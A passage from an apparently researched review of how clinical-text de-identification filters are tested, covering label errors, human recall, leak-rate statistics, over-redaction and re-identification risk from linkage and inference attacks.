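Correcting the labels also changed which instructions scored best. Sonnet got its highest F1 with the Safe Harbor instructions under the original labels, but under the corrected labels it did better with instructions that named the hospital's own identifiers, because removing those identifiers now counted as correct.

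Palacios and colleagues point out three biases in this exercise. They chose notes with unusually many disagreements, so the 12.5-point fall in recall doesn't apply to the whole collection. They re-marked only the 22 distinct terms the expert had confirmed, so other omissions probably remain. And the candidates came from the models' own output, which favours those models. The 49 confirmations are good evidence that the gold standard was incomplete, but they don't prove that all 414 items were identifiers.

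OpenAI found a similar problem in the main benchmark for Privacy Filter. De Bourcy and colleagues had GPT-5.4 review items that Privacy Filter had marked but the benchmark had not. GPT-5.4 classified about 10,000 of them, in 8,000 examples, as items the benchmark should have labeled. Human reviewers checked 100 of these decisions and agreed with every one.

OpenAI also checked the reverse case, items that the benchmark had labelled but Privacy Filter had left alone. GPT-5.4 agreed with human reviewers only 85% of the time, so OpenAI didn't use the model's decisions to change the labels. The main review could remove apparent false alarms but couldn't uncover identifiers that both the benchmark and Privacy Filter had missed. The corrected precision is probably fairer than the original figure, but the reported recall may still be too high.

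A hospital can reduce this problem by collecting candidates from several different filters and having people check them. But it should be careful about giving annotators a machine's labels to start from. *The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification*, which describes 2,100 Australian pathology reports, warns that although this saves time, it can lower label quality if the machine performs poorly. Two annotators who start with the same machine labels may also overlook the same omission, and their agreement would then make the labels look more reliable than they are.

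### How good is a human annotator?

Developers sometimes compare their filters with "human level" performance, but human performance varies a lot. When Neamatullah and colleagues built the gold standard for deid, three clinicians independently marked identifiers in the nursing notes. The table shows how many they found individually and in groups, where an identifier counts as found if anyone in the group marked it.

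| Clinicians | Lowest recall | Highest recall | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 63% | 94% | 81% |
| Two | 89% | 98% | 94% |
| Three | 98% | 99% | 98% |

A filter with 81% recall would match the average clinician in this study but still miss almost one identifier in five. People, like filters, also miss some of the same identifiers as each other. If the clinicians' misses had been unrelated, two clinicians together should have found at least 96% of the identifiers, and three at least 99%.

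Even these figures may be too high. The researchers completed the gold standard by running an early version of deid to look for identifiers the clinicians had missed, and a fourth clinician settled disagreements. An identifier that all three clinicians and the program missed would not be in the gold standard. This process also gave deid an advantage over tools that work differently.

The same problem affects deid's estimated 94.3% recall on new notes. Fourteen reviewers each read about 130 filtered notes, with a financial reward for whoever found the most remaining identifiers. They found about 27 per 100,000 words. The researchers estimated from the earlier notes that there were originally 474 per 100,000 words, which gives the 94.3%. But if the reviewers caught only 81% of the remaining identifiers, the average clinician's rate on the earlier notes, the true recall would be about 93%.

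Human reviewers did much better in Kuo and colleagues' Oxford study, where one clinician found 98.6% of the identifying words that a more senior colleague had marked. Radiology and pathology reports are probably easier to read than nursing notes. The clinicians disagreed only when one of them hadn't noticed a word, and once someone pointed it out, they always agreed on whether it was an identifier.

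Microsoft's service, with 95.0% recall in the Oxford test, would therefore be better than a human by the 2008 average but worse by the Oxford figure. Kuo and colleagues suggest using accepted practice as the yardstick instead, noting that the service did about as well as deid, which had been used to de-identify hospital data widely used in research. But researchers had to sign an agreement to get those data, so the precedent supports accepting about 94% recall only with such an agreement in place.

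### Invented notes and reused ones

Since hospitals can rarely share real identifiers, most public tests use surrogates or entirely synthetic text. Burkin ran the same filters on synthetic search queries written by GPT-4o and on two sets of hospital notes with surrogate identifiers. One of the filters was GLiNER, a general-purpose tagger. These are the recall figures:

| Filter | Synthetic queries | Nursing notes | Refilled discharge summaries |
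|---|---|---|---|
| Burkin's full combination | 99.7% | 98.9% | 95.3% |
| Stanford and Penn tagger | 99.7% | 96.1% | 73.8% |
| GLiNER | 99.2% | 76.8% | 61.7% |
| deid with local lists | 85.9% | 97.3% | 92.1% |

The first three filters score almost the same on the synthetic queries but very differently on hospital notes. A hospital that relied on the queries would choose GLiNER over deid, even though deid did far better on both sets of notes.

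Surrogates can favour one filter over another even when the rest of the note is real. If the invented names come from the same public list that a filter uses, the filter will find them too easily. If the invented towns are on no list, a filter that depends on lists will do worse than it would with real towns. The second problem affected deid on the discharge summaries, where Burkin's combination led it by 3.2 points, but by only about 1.5 points without the fictional hospitals and cities.

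Some published scores don't come from tests. *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (Imanov, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) proposes standard documents for medical AI systems and includes a worked example with synthetic notes. One table gives a model an F1 of 98.4% for de-identification. According to the text, the numbers are realistic placeholders that a developer should replace with real results. Someone who read only the table could cite the score as a real measurement.

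Researchers also reuse the same few datasets, so there are fewer independent results than papers. Most earlier studies used the i2b2 notes, which were closed to new users when Burkin wrote in 2026.

Reuse also makes it more likely that a filter was trained on the test data. The public deid package includes the identifiers from the nursing notes, and the synthetic queries are public too. A language model trained on web pages may have seen either. If it had, nobody could tell how much of its score came from memorization, though the score wouldn't necessarily be wrong.

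Developers can control their own training data more easily. Imanov and colleagues recommend keeping all of a patient's notes in either the training set or the test set, because a tagger could otherwise learn a name from a training note and recognise it in a test note. They also recommend comparing each test note with the training notes and reporting how many are near-duplicates at several similarity thresholds.

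### Who ran the test?

A developer that tests its own filter makes many honest choices that can affect the result. For example, OpenAI decided how to match the benchmark's labels to Privacy Filter's eight categories and left out kinds of detail that the model doesn't cover. That is reasonable for measuring how well the model does its intended job, but a hospital that needs to remove the excluded details would see lower recall. De Bourcy and colleagues advise users to test Privacy Filter on their own kind of text before relying on it.

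The Oxford test of Microsoft's service is more independent because outside researchers ran it, although Microsoft paid for the computing. Outsiders can't always run such a test. Palacios and colleagues couldn't include the John Snow Labs software in their comparison because of its licensing terms, and they acknowledge that the comparison may therefore understate what the best conventional filters can do.

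### What a clean sample can prove

A hospital can check its own filter by drawing a random sample of filtered text and having people search it for leaks. If they find none, the leak rate may still be above zero. Suppose the filter leaks a share p of all items. The chance of finding no leaks in n independent items is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

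p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

With 300 items and no leaks, the upper limit on the leak rate is about 1%. If the true rate were 1%, a sample of 300 would contain no leaks only 4.9% of the time. The hospital would need about 3,000 items without a leak to lower the limit to 0.1%. With one leak in 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

By the same rule, OpenAI's 100 correct decisions out of 100 are compatible with an error rate of up to 3%, if the reviewers chose the decisions at random. The rule doesn't apply to the 49 confirmed identifiers in the children's cancer notes because they weren't a random sample. If they had been, the limit would be about 6%.

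If the hospital samples 300 notes, the limit applies to the share of notes with a leak, but if it samples 300 identifiers, the limit applies to the share of identifiers missed. If the filter missed 1% of identifiers independently, a discharge summary with 60 identifiers would still have about a 45% chance of containing a leak.

The items must also be independent. Three hundred identifiers from ten patients are much weaker evidence than 300 from different patients, because a filter that misses an unusual surname once will probably miss it again. Burkin allowed for this by bootstrapping, which meant repeatedly drawing patients at random, with all their notes, and recalculating recall each time. Privacy Filter's recall on the nursing notes ranged from 26% to 39%. Treating all 889 identifiers as independent would have given about 30% to 36%, a range half as wide.

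Bootstrapping can't measure uncertainty when a filter makes no mistakes in the sample, because every resample also contains no mistakes. Kuo and colleagues report that Llama-3-8B found 100% of phone numbers, with a 95% range of 100% to 100%. The records contained 334 phone numbers, so even if they were independent, the model could be missing up to 0.9%.

All these limits assume that the reviewers notice every leak. If they catch only 81%, a sample of 300 in which they find no leaks gives a limit of about 1.2%. The result also applies only to the kind of text in the sample, so a hospital should test again when it adds a new type of note or changes the filter.

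### What a report should state

Imanov and colleagues say developers reporting on de-identified text should define what counts as identifying, name the method and its version, and explain how people sampled and checked the results. Developers should also give confidence limits, describe the kinds of error found, estimate how many identifiers remain and which notes are riskiest, and state who can use the text and on what conditions.

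For a filter's score to be useful, readers also need the scoring rule, the results for each kind of identifier, and the number of notes with anything left in them. They need to know who labelled the notes, whether the developers had used those notes before, and who paid for the test. A hospital could put the most important result in a few sentences, as in this invented example:

> We drew 300 filtered discharge summaries at random from this year's records, one per patient. The developers had not seen these summaries. Two nurses read each one separately. They found identifiers in two, each a relative's first name. The 95% upper limit on the share of summaries containing identifiers is about 2.1%, assuming the nurses missed nothing.

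## How much leaks, and how much harmless text is lost?

Even at 99% recall, a filter can leave an identifier in almost one note in five. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 notes with 20 identifiers each. The filter misses 1% of the 200,000 identifiers, or 2,000. If the misses are independent, about 82% of the notes (0.99²⁰) have every identifier removed, and the other 1,800 or so still contain at least one. At 95% recall, the filter misses 10,000 identifiers and only 36% of the notes are fully clean.

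In general, if recall is r and each note has k identifiers, the share of clean notes is rᵏ:

| Recall | 5 identifiers per note | 20 per note | 60 per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% clean | 36% clean | 5% clean |
| 99% | 95% clean | 82% clean | 55% clean |
| 99.9% | 99.5% clean | 98% clean | 94% clean |

To make 99% of the 20-identifier notes clean, the filter would need a recall of 99.95%.

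The formula assumes that a filter does as well on long notes as on short ones, which may be too optimistic. When Aghakasiri and colleagues grouped notes by length, the F1 of all three filters they examined fell by 5% to 25% as the notes got longer. They had expected this of Llama 3.3, because language models often do worse on long inputs. But ClinicalBERT reads only 512 tokens at a time, so length itself is unlikely to explain its decline. Long notes may contain harder material. We also can't tell from F1 how much of the decline came from leaks and how much from over-redaction.

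### What if the misses cluster?

Misses may cluster, because a filter can handle ordinary notes almost perfectly and then fail throughout a note with an unfamiliar layout. In the example, 80% of notes would be clean if each of the 2,000 misses fell in a different note, but 99% would be clean if they all fell in 100 notes. The formula's 82% is therefore close to the worst case. When misses cluster, fewer notes contain a leak, but each of those notes reveals more about the patient.

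The identifiers that Oracle's RedactOR missed seem to have been clustered in certain notes, since 79 of its 100 test notes had no misses. Notes in the 2014 i2b2 corpus contain about 22 identifiers on average. If the test notes were typical and the misses were independent, RedactOR's 95.3% recall would have left only about 35 notes with no misses.

The formula predicts the leak rate of the Greek program Morpheus almost exactly. Its 500 test notes averaged 16 identifiers each, so its 96.6% recall predicts a leak in about 42% of notes. Rorris and colleagues found leaks in 42.0% of them. But the misses weren't really independent. Morpheus repeatedly made the same mistake with the hospital's name in the letterhead, and since each note has only one letterhead, these misses were spread across many notes.

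Researchers have begun to directly report the share of documents with a leak. Brundage (2026), in *Synthetic Data for Veterinary EHR De-identification*, used this share as the main safety measure for taggers that process vets' notes. Adding 10,382 synthetic notes to one tagger's training data lowered the share of notes with a leak from 6.3% to 4.0%. These figures look low partly because only 29% of the test notes contained any identifier. Among those notes, the share fell from about 22% to 14%.

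Brundage also found that F1 and leakage can both rise. Training on a larger share of synthetic notes without identifiers made the tagger more precise, which raised F1. But the tagger also missed more of the rarer kinds of identifier, so more notes leaked.

Scanned pages are even harder to filter. In *LeakageBench*, Vijaya Kumar, Venkatesh and Yamshchikov (2026) tested filters on 500 images of business documents, which averaged almost nine sensitive items each (names, contact details and reference numbers). The best system, GPT-5.5 with a tool for zooming in on the page, missed at least one item on 96.8% of the pages that had any. But the scoring was strict. An item counted as caught only if the system drew a box that closely matched the annotators' box and gave the right type, so a reader would not have seen some of the items counted as missed.

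### How likely is a leak to identify someone?

Most leaks don't reveal a patient's name. Of the Greek notes, 42% contained some leftover identifying information, but only 10.4% contained any linked to the patient, and this was usually a fragment, such as a month and year from the patient's history. Only 0.6% contained a complete detail linked to a patient.

In *A unified framework for evaluating the risk of re-identification*, Scaiano, Middleton and colleagues (2016) show how to convert recall into a probability of re-identification. They assume that one leaked direct identifier is enough to identify the patient, but that indirect identifiers are enough only if at least two leak from the same document. Both assumptions are deliberately cautious, since a leaked "James", for example, would rarely identify anyone. The second is based on studies of pairs such as date of birth and postal code,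 which are unique for nearly everyone in Canada and the Netherlands and for about 63% of people in the US.

For direct identifiers, the framework uses "all-or-nothing" recall, the share of documents in which the filter catches every instance. When Scaiano and colleagues ran a rule-based filter on the 2006 i2b2 notes, its ordinary recall for direct identifiers was 80%, but its all-or-nothing recall was 19%.

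They then combine the different kinds of direct identifier. If a share w of documents contains a certain kind, and the filter's all-or-nothing recall for it is r, then:

Direct risk = 1 − [1 − w₁(1 − r₁)] × [1 − w₂(1 − r₂)] × …

Suppose every note contains the patient's name and 30% also contain a phone number, and all-or-nothing recall is 98% for names and 95% for phone numbers. The risk that a note leaks at least one of them is 1 − (0.98 × 0.985), or about 3.5%.

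For indirect identifiers, let r be ordinary recall, n the number of different details in a document, and m the number of times each one appears. The chance that a given detail leaks at least once is q = 1 − rᵐ. The chance that two or more leak is:

Indirect risk = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ − nq(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹

With five details and 95% recall, the risk of leaking at least two is 2.3% if each detail appears once and 7.8% if each appears twice. The formula treats every mention as a separate chance to fail. This tends to overstate the risk, because a filter that catches a date once will probably catch it again. On the i2b2 notes, the formula predicted that 46.7% of documents would leak at least two indirect identifiers, but the actual figure was 37.0%.

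Two further adjustments can make the risk much smaller, though the filter misses just as much. If the filter inserts surrogates, a reader may not be able to tell a leaked name from the invented ones. Based on earlier experiments, Scaiano and colleagues assume that a reader spots one leak in ten, provided recall is reasonably high. If the hospital doesn't publish the notes, they also multiply the risk by the probability that a recipient tries to identify someone. In the example, surrogates would reduce the 3.5% risk to 0.35%, and a one-in-ten chance of an attempt would reduce it further to 0.035%.

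Scaiano and colleagues applied this approach to 120 documents from the University of Michigan. The filter had missed 2.4% of direct identifiers and 12.4% of indirect ones, but they estimated the re-identification risks at 0.74% and 0.22%, respectively, and judged both acceptable. Their limit on the risk from indirect identifiers was 20%, based on a common rule against publishing table cells that describe fewer than five people. For published reports of clinical trials, European and Canadian regulators recommend a stricter limit of 9%, according to *Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report*.

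The Michigan estimates depend on assumptions about surrogates and attackers that the study did not test. Four of the eight researchers also had a financial interest in a company that develops de-identification software. The framework counts only the kinds of detail that the filter was looking for, so "retired lighthouse keeper" would add nothing to the estimate. Experiments that vary the number of such details in a text can measure their effect.

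Some direct evidence suggests that the one-leak rule is too pessimistic. *Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports using transformer-based neural networks* (Meldau, Bista and colleagues, 2024) tested a tagger for names on 5,042 reports of suspected side effects sent to a UK scheme. Of the 71 reports that contained a name, 13 still had at least part of one after filtering. An expert judged that the leak identified someone directly in one report and could do so when combined with other details in two more. In the other ten, the leak was typically initials or part of a name. This is one person's judgement of 13 reports, but it suggests that counting every leaked name as a re-identification can overstate the risk several times over.

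### Why rare targets mean many false alarms

Suppose an AI model writes a million replies, and 0.1% of them, or 1,000, contain something sensitive. An output filter with 99% recall catches 990. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless replies, it produces 9,990 false alarms. Only 9% of the roughly 11,000 flagged replies are then sensitive.

If s is the share of replies that are sensitive and f is the false alarm rate, then:

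Precision = (recall × s) / [recall × s + f × (1 − s)]

Here is the same filter on four different sets of a million replies:

| Share of replies that are sensitive | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 495,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 1% | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |

A developer who tested this filter on an equal mix of sensitive and harmless replies could truthfully report 99% precision. In use, where only 0.1% of replies are sensitive, ten of every eleven flags would be wrong. For even half the flags to be right, the developer would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1% to about 0.1%.

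The side-effect reports have the same problem, since fewer than one word in a thousand was part of a name. Meldau and colleagues' tagger wrongly marked only 0.05% of the other words, but its precision was 55%. Neamatullah and colleagues report that the rule-based program deid had a false alarm rate of 0.2% on the nursing notes used to develop it. That rate is four times the tagger's, but deid's precision was higher, at 75%, because identifiers were more common in those notes.

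Precision is therefore a poor way to compare over-redaction across different kinds of text. The share of harmless text that a filter removes is easier to interpret. In *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data*, Hellemans, Stroobants and colleagues (2026) measured this share on Dutch-language notes from a Belgian general practice. A general-purpose detector from OpenAI removed 11.5% of the characters that weren't part of an identifier, while a tagger trained on notes from a Belgian hospital removed 0.3%.

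The OpenAI detector's heavier redaction didn't make it safer. In the same team's test on hospital notes, it found 72.1% of the identifying text, while the hospital-trained tagger found 98.9%. Most of the harmless text the tagger removed in that test was a few extra characters next to a real identifier. Losing those characters usually matters less than losing a word from a diagnosis.

### What kind of text is lost?

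Aghakasiri and colleagues had a computer scientist and physicians examine 500 wrong removals from each of several filters. They counted how many had changed clinical information, for example by deleting a dose or the word "stop" from "stop smoking". One of the filters, Deidentify, combines a trained tagger with patterns. The last column of the table is an estimate that applies each filter's share to all its wrong removals:

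| Filter | Notes | Wrong removals | Share that changed clinical information | Clinical changes per note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | Referral letters | 2,404 | 18% | 2 |
| Deidentify, modified | Referral letters | 18,485 | 4% | 4 |
| ClinicalBERT with Presidio | Referral letters | 29,609 | 3% | 4 |
| ClinicalBERT | Discharge summaries | 16,532 | 53% | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 | Discharge summaries | 50,158 | 50% | 13 |
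| Deidentify | Discharge summaries | 31,381 | 89% | 14 |

On the referral letters, Llama's mistakes were the most likely to be harmful, but it made so few that it probably did the least harm overall. The other two filters mostly removed details of doctors and clinics, which the researchers had decided to keep. On the discharge summaries, ClinicalBERT probably did the least harm, though its developers had pretrained it on the collection they came from.

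Physicians rated between 68% and 87% of the clinical changes as serious, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment. A researcher counting diagnoses across thousands of notes might tolerate a few such errors per note, but someone using a filtered note to treat a patient could not.

Morpheus did better in a test designed to detect this kind of damage. Rorris and colleagues marked 6,747 clinical items that should stay unchanged, and the program altered 2.8% of them. Three-quarters of the altered items were drug names or eponyms (terms named after people). Morpheus replaces these terms with surrogates (invented names or places), so nothing in the text shows the change. If it made this mistake in the lighthouse keeper's note, she might appear to have "Marsh's disease".

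Having physicians check every filter this way is too expensive, so researchers have tried to automate the job. In one method, a model predicts diagnosis codes from the note before and after filtering, and the score is the overlap between the two sets of codes. Aghakasiri and colleagues compared these scores with human judgements of 20 notes. The correlation was −0.34 for the referral letters and 0.04 for the discharge summaries, so the scores were a very poor measure of how much clinical information survived. One reason is that many important losses, such as a changed test result or a missing piece of family history, don't alter the diagnosis codes.

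The researchers' own method uses a language model to check, 20 tokens at a time, whether the clinical meaning differs between the two versions. It did better, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.40. But on discharge summaries that Llama had filtered, it raised eight false alarms for every real change it found. It can't yet replace a physician, but it may be useful for choosing which passages a physician reads.

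### Where should a developer set the filter?

Most trained filters remove an item when its estimated probability of being sensitive exceeds a threshold, which the developer can choose. The right threshold depends on how bad a leak is compared with a wrongful removal. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general rule of choosing the action with the lowest expected loss.

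Suppose an item has probability p of being sensitive. Keeping it has an expected cost of p × C(leak), and removing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(removal). Removing it is cheaper whenever:

p > C(removal) / [C(removal) + C(leak)]

If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a leak is nine times as bad, it is 10%, and if a leak is 99 times as bad, it is 1%. This works only if the probabilities are accurate, so that about 10% of the items with a score of 10% really are sensitive. Otherwise, as *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) explains, the developer can try many thresholds on annotated examples and keep the one with the lowest total cost:

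Total cost = leaks × C(leak) + wrongful removals × C(removal)

Take the million replies again, and suppose the developer can choose between two settings. The strict one has 99% recall and a 1% false alarm rate, while the lenient one has 95% recall and a 0.1% false alarm rate. If blocking a harmless reply costs one unit, the totals are:

| Setting | Leaks | Harmless replies blocked | Total if a leak costs 100 | Total if a leak costs 1,000 |
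|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10 | 9,990 | 10,990 | 19,990 |
| Lenient | 50 | 999 | 5,999 | 50,999 |

The strict setting prevents 40 more leaks than the lenient one but blocks 8,991 more harmless replies. It is better only if a leak is more than about 225 times as bad as blocking a harmless reply. That is probably true for a password or a patient's HIV status, but probably not for a stray first name.

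Developers often decide how to balance leaks against lost text without saying how bad they consider each. Meldau and colleagues' tagger kept a word only if it assigned at least a 90% probability that the word was not a name. If its probabilities were accurate, that threshold treats a leaked name as nine times as bad as a lost word. When the researchers added handwritten rules, recall rose from 87% to 88% and precision fell from 55% to 26%. The rules caught two or three more parts of names and removed about 320 more harmless words, so they would be worth adding only if a leak were more than 100 times as bad as a lost word.

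*Improved de-identification of physician notes through integrative modeling* describes a system designed for high recall because the developers' ethics board had told them recall mattered most for privacy. The paper reports F10, a version of F1 that gives recall ten times the weight of precision. The system scored 98% on F10 but only 76% on F1 because its precision was low.

A developer can also set a separate threshold for each kind of item instead of a single one for all, because leaking a surname is worse than leaking a year, and losing a drug name is worse than losing a greeting. The formula still adds up leaks as if each did the same harm. In practice, once a note has revealed the patient's full name, repeating the name does little extra damage, but a second indirect identifier may make the patient recognisable. A hospital that releases whole notes should therefore also compare settings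 by the number of notes with a serious leak.

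## Can people be re-identified when the listed identifiers are gone?

People can still be re-identified, but the success rate varies widely. In one test on notes from a New York hospital system, a simulated attacker picked the right patient at most 0.34% of the time. Another test used interviews based on people who had publicised themselves online. After a filter had masked the names, at least one language model could still name the person in 85% of a sample. The difference comes largely from how much an attacker can learn about the person from other sources.

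### Linkage by birth date, sex and ZIP code

Linkage means matching the details in an anonymous record to a second source that lists the same details beside a name. Suppose a hospital releases a file without names, and an attacker also has the local voter register:

| Source | Name | Birth date | Sex | ZIP code | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital file | removed | 3 May 1939 | F | 04999 | Parkinson's disease |
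| Voter register | Margaret Oduya | 3 May 1939 | F | 04999 | not listed |

If only one woman in that ZIP code has that birth date, the diagnosis belongs to Margaret Oduya.

Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, showed how cheap re-identification could be. She bought the voter register for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for $20. It listed each voter's ZIP code, birth date and sex, and many US states were distributing hospital records that contained the same three details. Cambridge had five ZIP codes, so there were 365,000 possible combinations for 54,805 voters, enough for most voters to have a unique one. According to *How unique am I?*, a page from her AboutMyInfo project, her early targets included William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts, whose medical information she identified this way.

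Sweeney estimated from the 1990 census that the combination of ZIP code, birth date and sex was unique for 87% of the US population. The figure fell to 53% when the town replaced the ZIP code, and to 18% with the county. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the calculation and got 61% using the 1990 census and 63% using the 2000 census. Golle couldn't fully explain the gap because Sweeney's paper gave too little detail about its method. Several papers from 2026 still quote the 87%, but 63% is the safer figure because Golle published a method that anyone can repeat.

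Golle also calculated what happens when the details are less precise. The table shows the share of US residents who are unique by sex, place and date of birth:

| Date of birth | With five-digit ZIP code | With county |
|---|---|---|
| Year only | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Year and month | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Full date | 63.3% | 14.8% |

Dropping the day and month of birth almost eliminates uniqueness, which is why Safe Harbor keeps only the year. Older people have less protection because fewer people share their birth date. With the county and full birth date, 44% of the population share their combination with at most four others, compared with 63% of people over 60.

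A record can be unique without revealing whose it is. Sweeney's team later tried to name volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, who had put their genetic and health information online. *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier, 2013) reports that 579 of them had given all three details, and that the team named 241 of those, or 42%. The project confirmed that 97% of the names were right if nicknames counted as matches. The other volunteers' records may also have been unique, but the team had no public record that named them.

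Safe Harbor would have removed those volunteers' birth dates and ZIP codes. Risks can be much lower when a data holder blurs such details before release. *De-identification Methods for Open Health Data* describes insurance claims from 113,000 patients that researchers prepared for a public competition. One simulated attack on the blurred data correctly identified 0.84% of patients. The researchers expected an attacker using California voter registers to identify 0.0005%, which is less than one patient. The estimated risk for the same data thus differed by a factor of more than 1,000 between the two attacks.

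### Guessing what the filter removed

A hospital can make a column of birth dates less precise in one step, but any sentence of free text may contain a clue to the patient's identity. Ford and colleagues list unique sequences of events in a patient's history as one of the main routes to re-identification, along with missed identifiers and broken encryption of pseudonyms.

*Paradox of De-identification* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a note saying that a patient is pregnant and loves dressage. Even without a birth date or ZIP code, a reader can infer that the patient is an adult woman who probably lives in a wealthy area. The filter has removed the stated facts but left others that correlate with them.

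The researchers tested how much a model could recover in this way. They took 222,949 notes about 170,283 patients of NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, and cleaned them with the rule-based filter Philter. They then trained copies of BERT, a small language model, to guess the patient's sex, borough, type of insurance and area income (above or below the median), and the year and month of the note. They tested the models on patients whose notes were not in the training data.

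The models predicted all six attributes better than chance, even with only 1,000 training examples. They predicted sex with more than 99.7% accuracy, but month only slightly better than chance. Safe Harbor requires hospitals to remove boroughs and months, but not sex, insurance type or year.

The researchers also varied what the model could read when predicting a patient's borough. They report AUC, which is roughly how often a model ranks a patient who lives in a given borough above one who doesn't. A score of 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

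| What the model read | AUC for borough |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 58.6 |
| Note cleaned with Philter | 78.4 |
| Full note | 82.8 |

Cleaning the notes removed only about 14% of the model's advantage over chance. Jiang and colleagues attribute the rest to inference, but some of it may come from identifiers that Philter missed, such as the name of a Brooklyn clinic. The full notes can't have stated the borough very often, or a model given them should have scored close to 100. The gap between the two scores may be small partly because the filter had little to remove.

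The paper calls de-identification a paradox because the medical content that researchers need also identifies patients. The table supports this only weakly. A model given the diagnosis did only a little better than chance, so most of the signal came from the rest of the note. Some of that signal is medical, such as drugs and test results, but some is probably social detail that many researchers don't need.

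### What does a rate of 0.34% mean?

Jiang and colleagues then used the guesses to look for individual patients. For each cleaned note, their simulated attacker did the following:

1. The attacker used the models to guess the six attributes, sometimes allowing several answers for one attribute, such as the two likeliest boroughs.
2. The attacker selected everyone on a list of patients who matched those guesses.
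3. The attacker picked one of them at random.

The chance of success is:

Risk = probability that the patient is in the selected group × 1 / size of the group

For example, if the right patient is in the group 10% of the time and the group contains 29 people, the risk is 0.10 / 29, or about 0.34%. Allowing more answers makes the group more likely to include the patient, but also makes it bigger. The researchers tried every combination, and the best had a success rate of 0.34%. An attacker who always guessed the most common answer for each attribute would have succeeded at most 0.0091% of the time, so the models raised the risk about 37-fold.

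The attack was still wrong about 293 times out of 294, and the attacker could not have told which pick was right. Two assumptions also helped the attacker. The list contained every patient, whereas a real attacker would probably have a partial one, and the attacker had training notes from the same hospital system with the correct answers attached. An attacker also needs access to the cleaned notes, which is why Ford and colleagues consider the risk very low when researchers can read the notes only in a secure setting.

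Other assumptions made the attack weaker than a real one might be. BERT dates from 2018 and is tiny by current standards. A real attacker would look up the 29 people instead of picking one at random. The six attributes also leave out the most revealing details in many notes, so an average of 0.34% is a poor measure of the risk to a patient with an unusual life or a rare disease.

The success rate also depends on the length of the list. If the list were ten times as long with the same mix of patients, each group would be ten times as large, and the rate would fall to 0.034%. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) also note in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that a larger pool of candidates makes matching harder.

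For this reason, Jiang and colleagues' largest estimate is unsound. They apply the 0.34% rate to 278 million urban Americans and conclude that accepting such a risk would expose more than 800,000 people. But an attacker searching for 278 million people would need a list of that size. In the test, 0.34% of about 17,000 patients is about 58. If both the list and the number of notes grew tenfold, the expected number of correct picks would still be about 58. A national attacker could also guess each patient's state and city, so the true figure would be higher than 58, but it can't be calculated by multiplying the New York rate by the population.

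### Measuring risk instead of recall

Recall counts removing a patient's sex the same as removing a birth date, though the birth date is far more identifying. It also counts removing "California" the same as removing "Rhode Island", though far fewer people live in Rhode Island. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that accounts for these differences.

The texts were based on real US census records, chosen because the people in them would be easy to single out. Each text contained five indirect identifiers, such as occupation, race or marital status, that together gave at least a 90% chance of picking the right person out of the US population. Most also contained one invented direct identifier, such as a phone number. GPT-4.1 wrote a medical appointment, a chatbot conversation or a work meeting around these details.

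After a filter had processed the text, GPT-4.1 tried to guess each detail. If it recovered a direct identifier, the researchers counted the person as re-identified. Otherwise, they used the indirect identifiers it had guessed correctly to estimate the chance that someone with those details was the right person. If that chance was above 20%, equivalent to picking at random from fewer than five people, they also counted the person as re-identified.

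They tested 12 filters on three kinds of text. In the first, the writer stated the details plainly. In the second, the writer used slang, odd formatting or partial masking. In the third, the text only implied the indirect identifiers and contained no direct ones. These are the re-identification rates, where a lower figure is better:

| Filter | Plainly stated | Unusually written | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|
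| None | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Microsoft's Azure detector | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 with a prompt from Anthropic | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| Average of all 12 filters | 44% | 69% | 28% |

The filters helped least with implied details, and hardly at all. The average re-identification rate for these texts was the lowest, at 28%, but it was only 32% without a filter. With one filter, a tagger called UniNER, the rate rose to 37%, probably by chance, since there were only about 100 texts of each kind.

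Many filters also failed on unusual writing, including GPT-4.1, whose rate more than doubled. Azure had the lowest rates for stated details but removed a lot of harmless text. When the writer stated the details plainly, most filters caught the direct identifiers, and most of the remaining risk came from the indirect ones.

The risk of re-identification rises quickly as a text reveals more about a person. In texts with one direct identifier and no indirect ones, GPT-4.1 missed 1% of the identifiers and the weakest of four filters missed 33%. When each text had five direct identifiers, the attacker re-identified 94% of people after the weakest filter had run. When each text had nine indirect identifiers and no direct ones, the attacker re-identified 60% of people after Presidio had run. A long medical record or chat history could easily contain nine indirect identifiers.

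These rates don't apply to ordinary text, because Krčo and colleagues deliberately chose people who were easy to single out. The test also only estimates how few people share the recovered details, and didn't require the attacker to find anyone. GPT-4.1 both wrote and attacked the texts, so it may have been unusually good at interpreting its own hints.

### Do the results hold in another country?

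Chew, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI*, rebuilt the test for Malaysia using local census data, names, addresses and identity numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the texts in Malaysian English and Bahasa Malaysia, the national language, and also served as the attacker.

| Filter | English, plain | English, unusual | English, implied | Bahasa, plain | Bahasa, unusual |
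|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91% | 35% | 100% | 96% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 with Anthropic's prompt | 21% | 24% | 7% | 20% | 37% |
| OpenAI's Privacy Filter | 18% | 59% | 18% | 42% | 83% |
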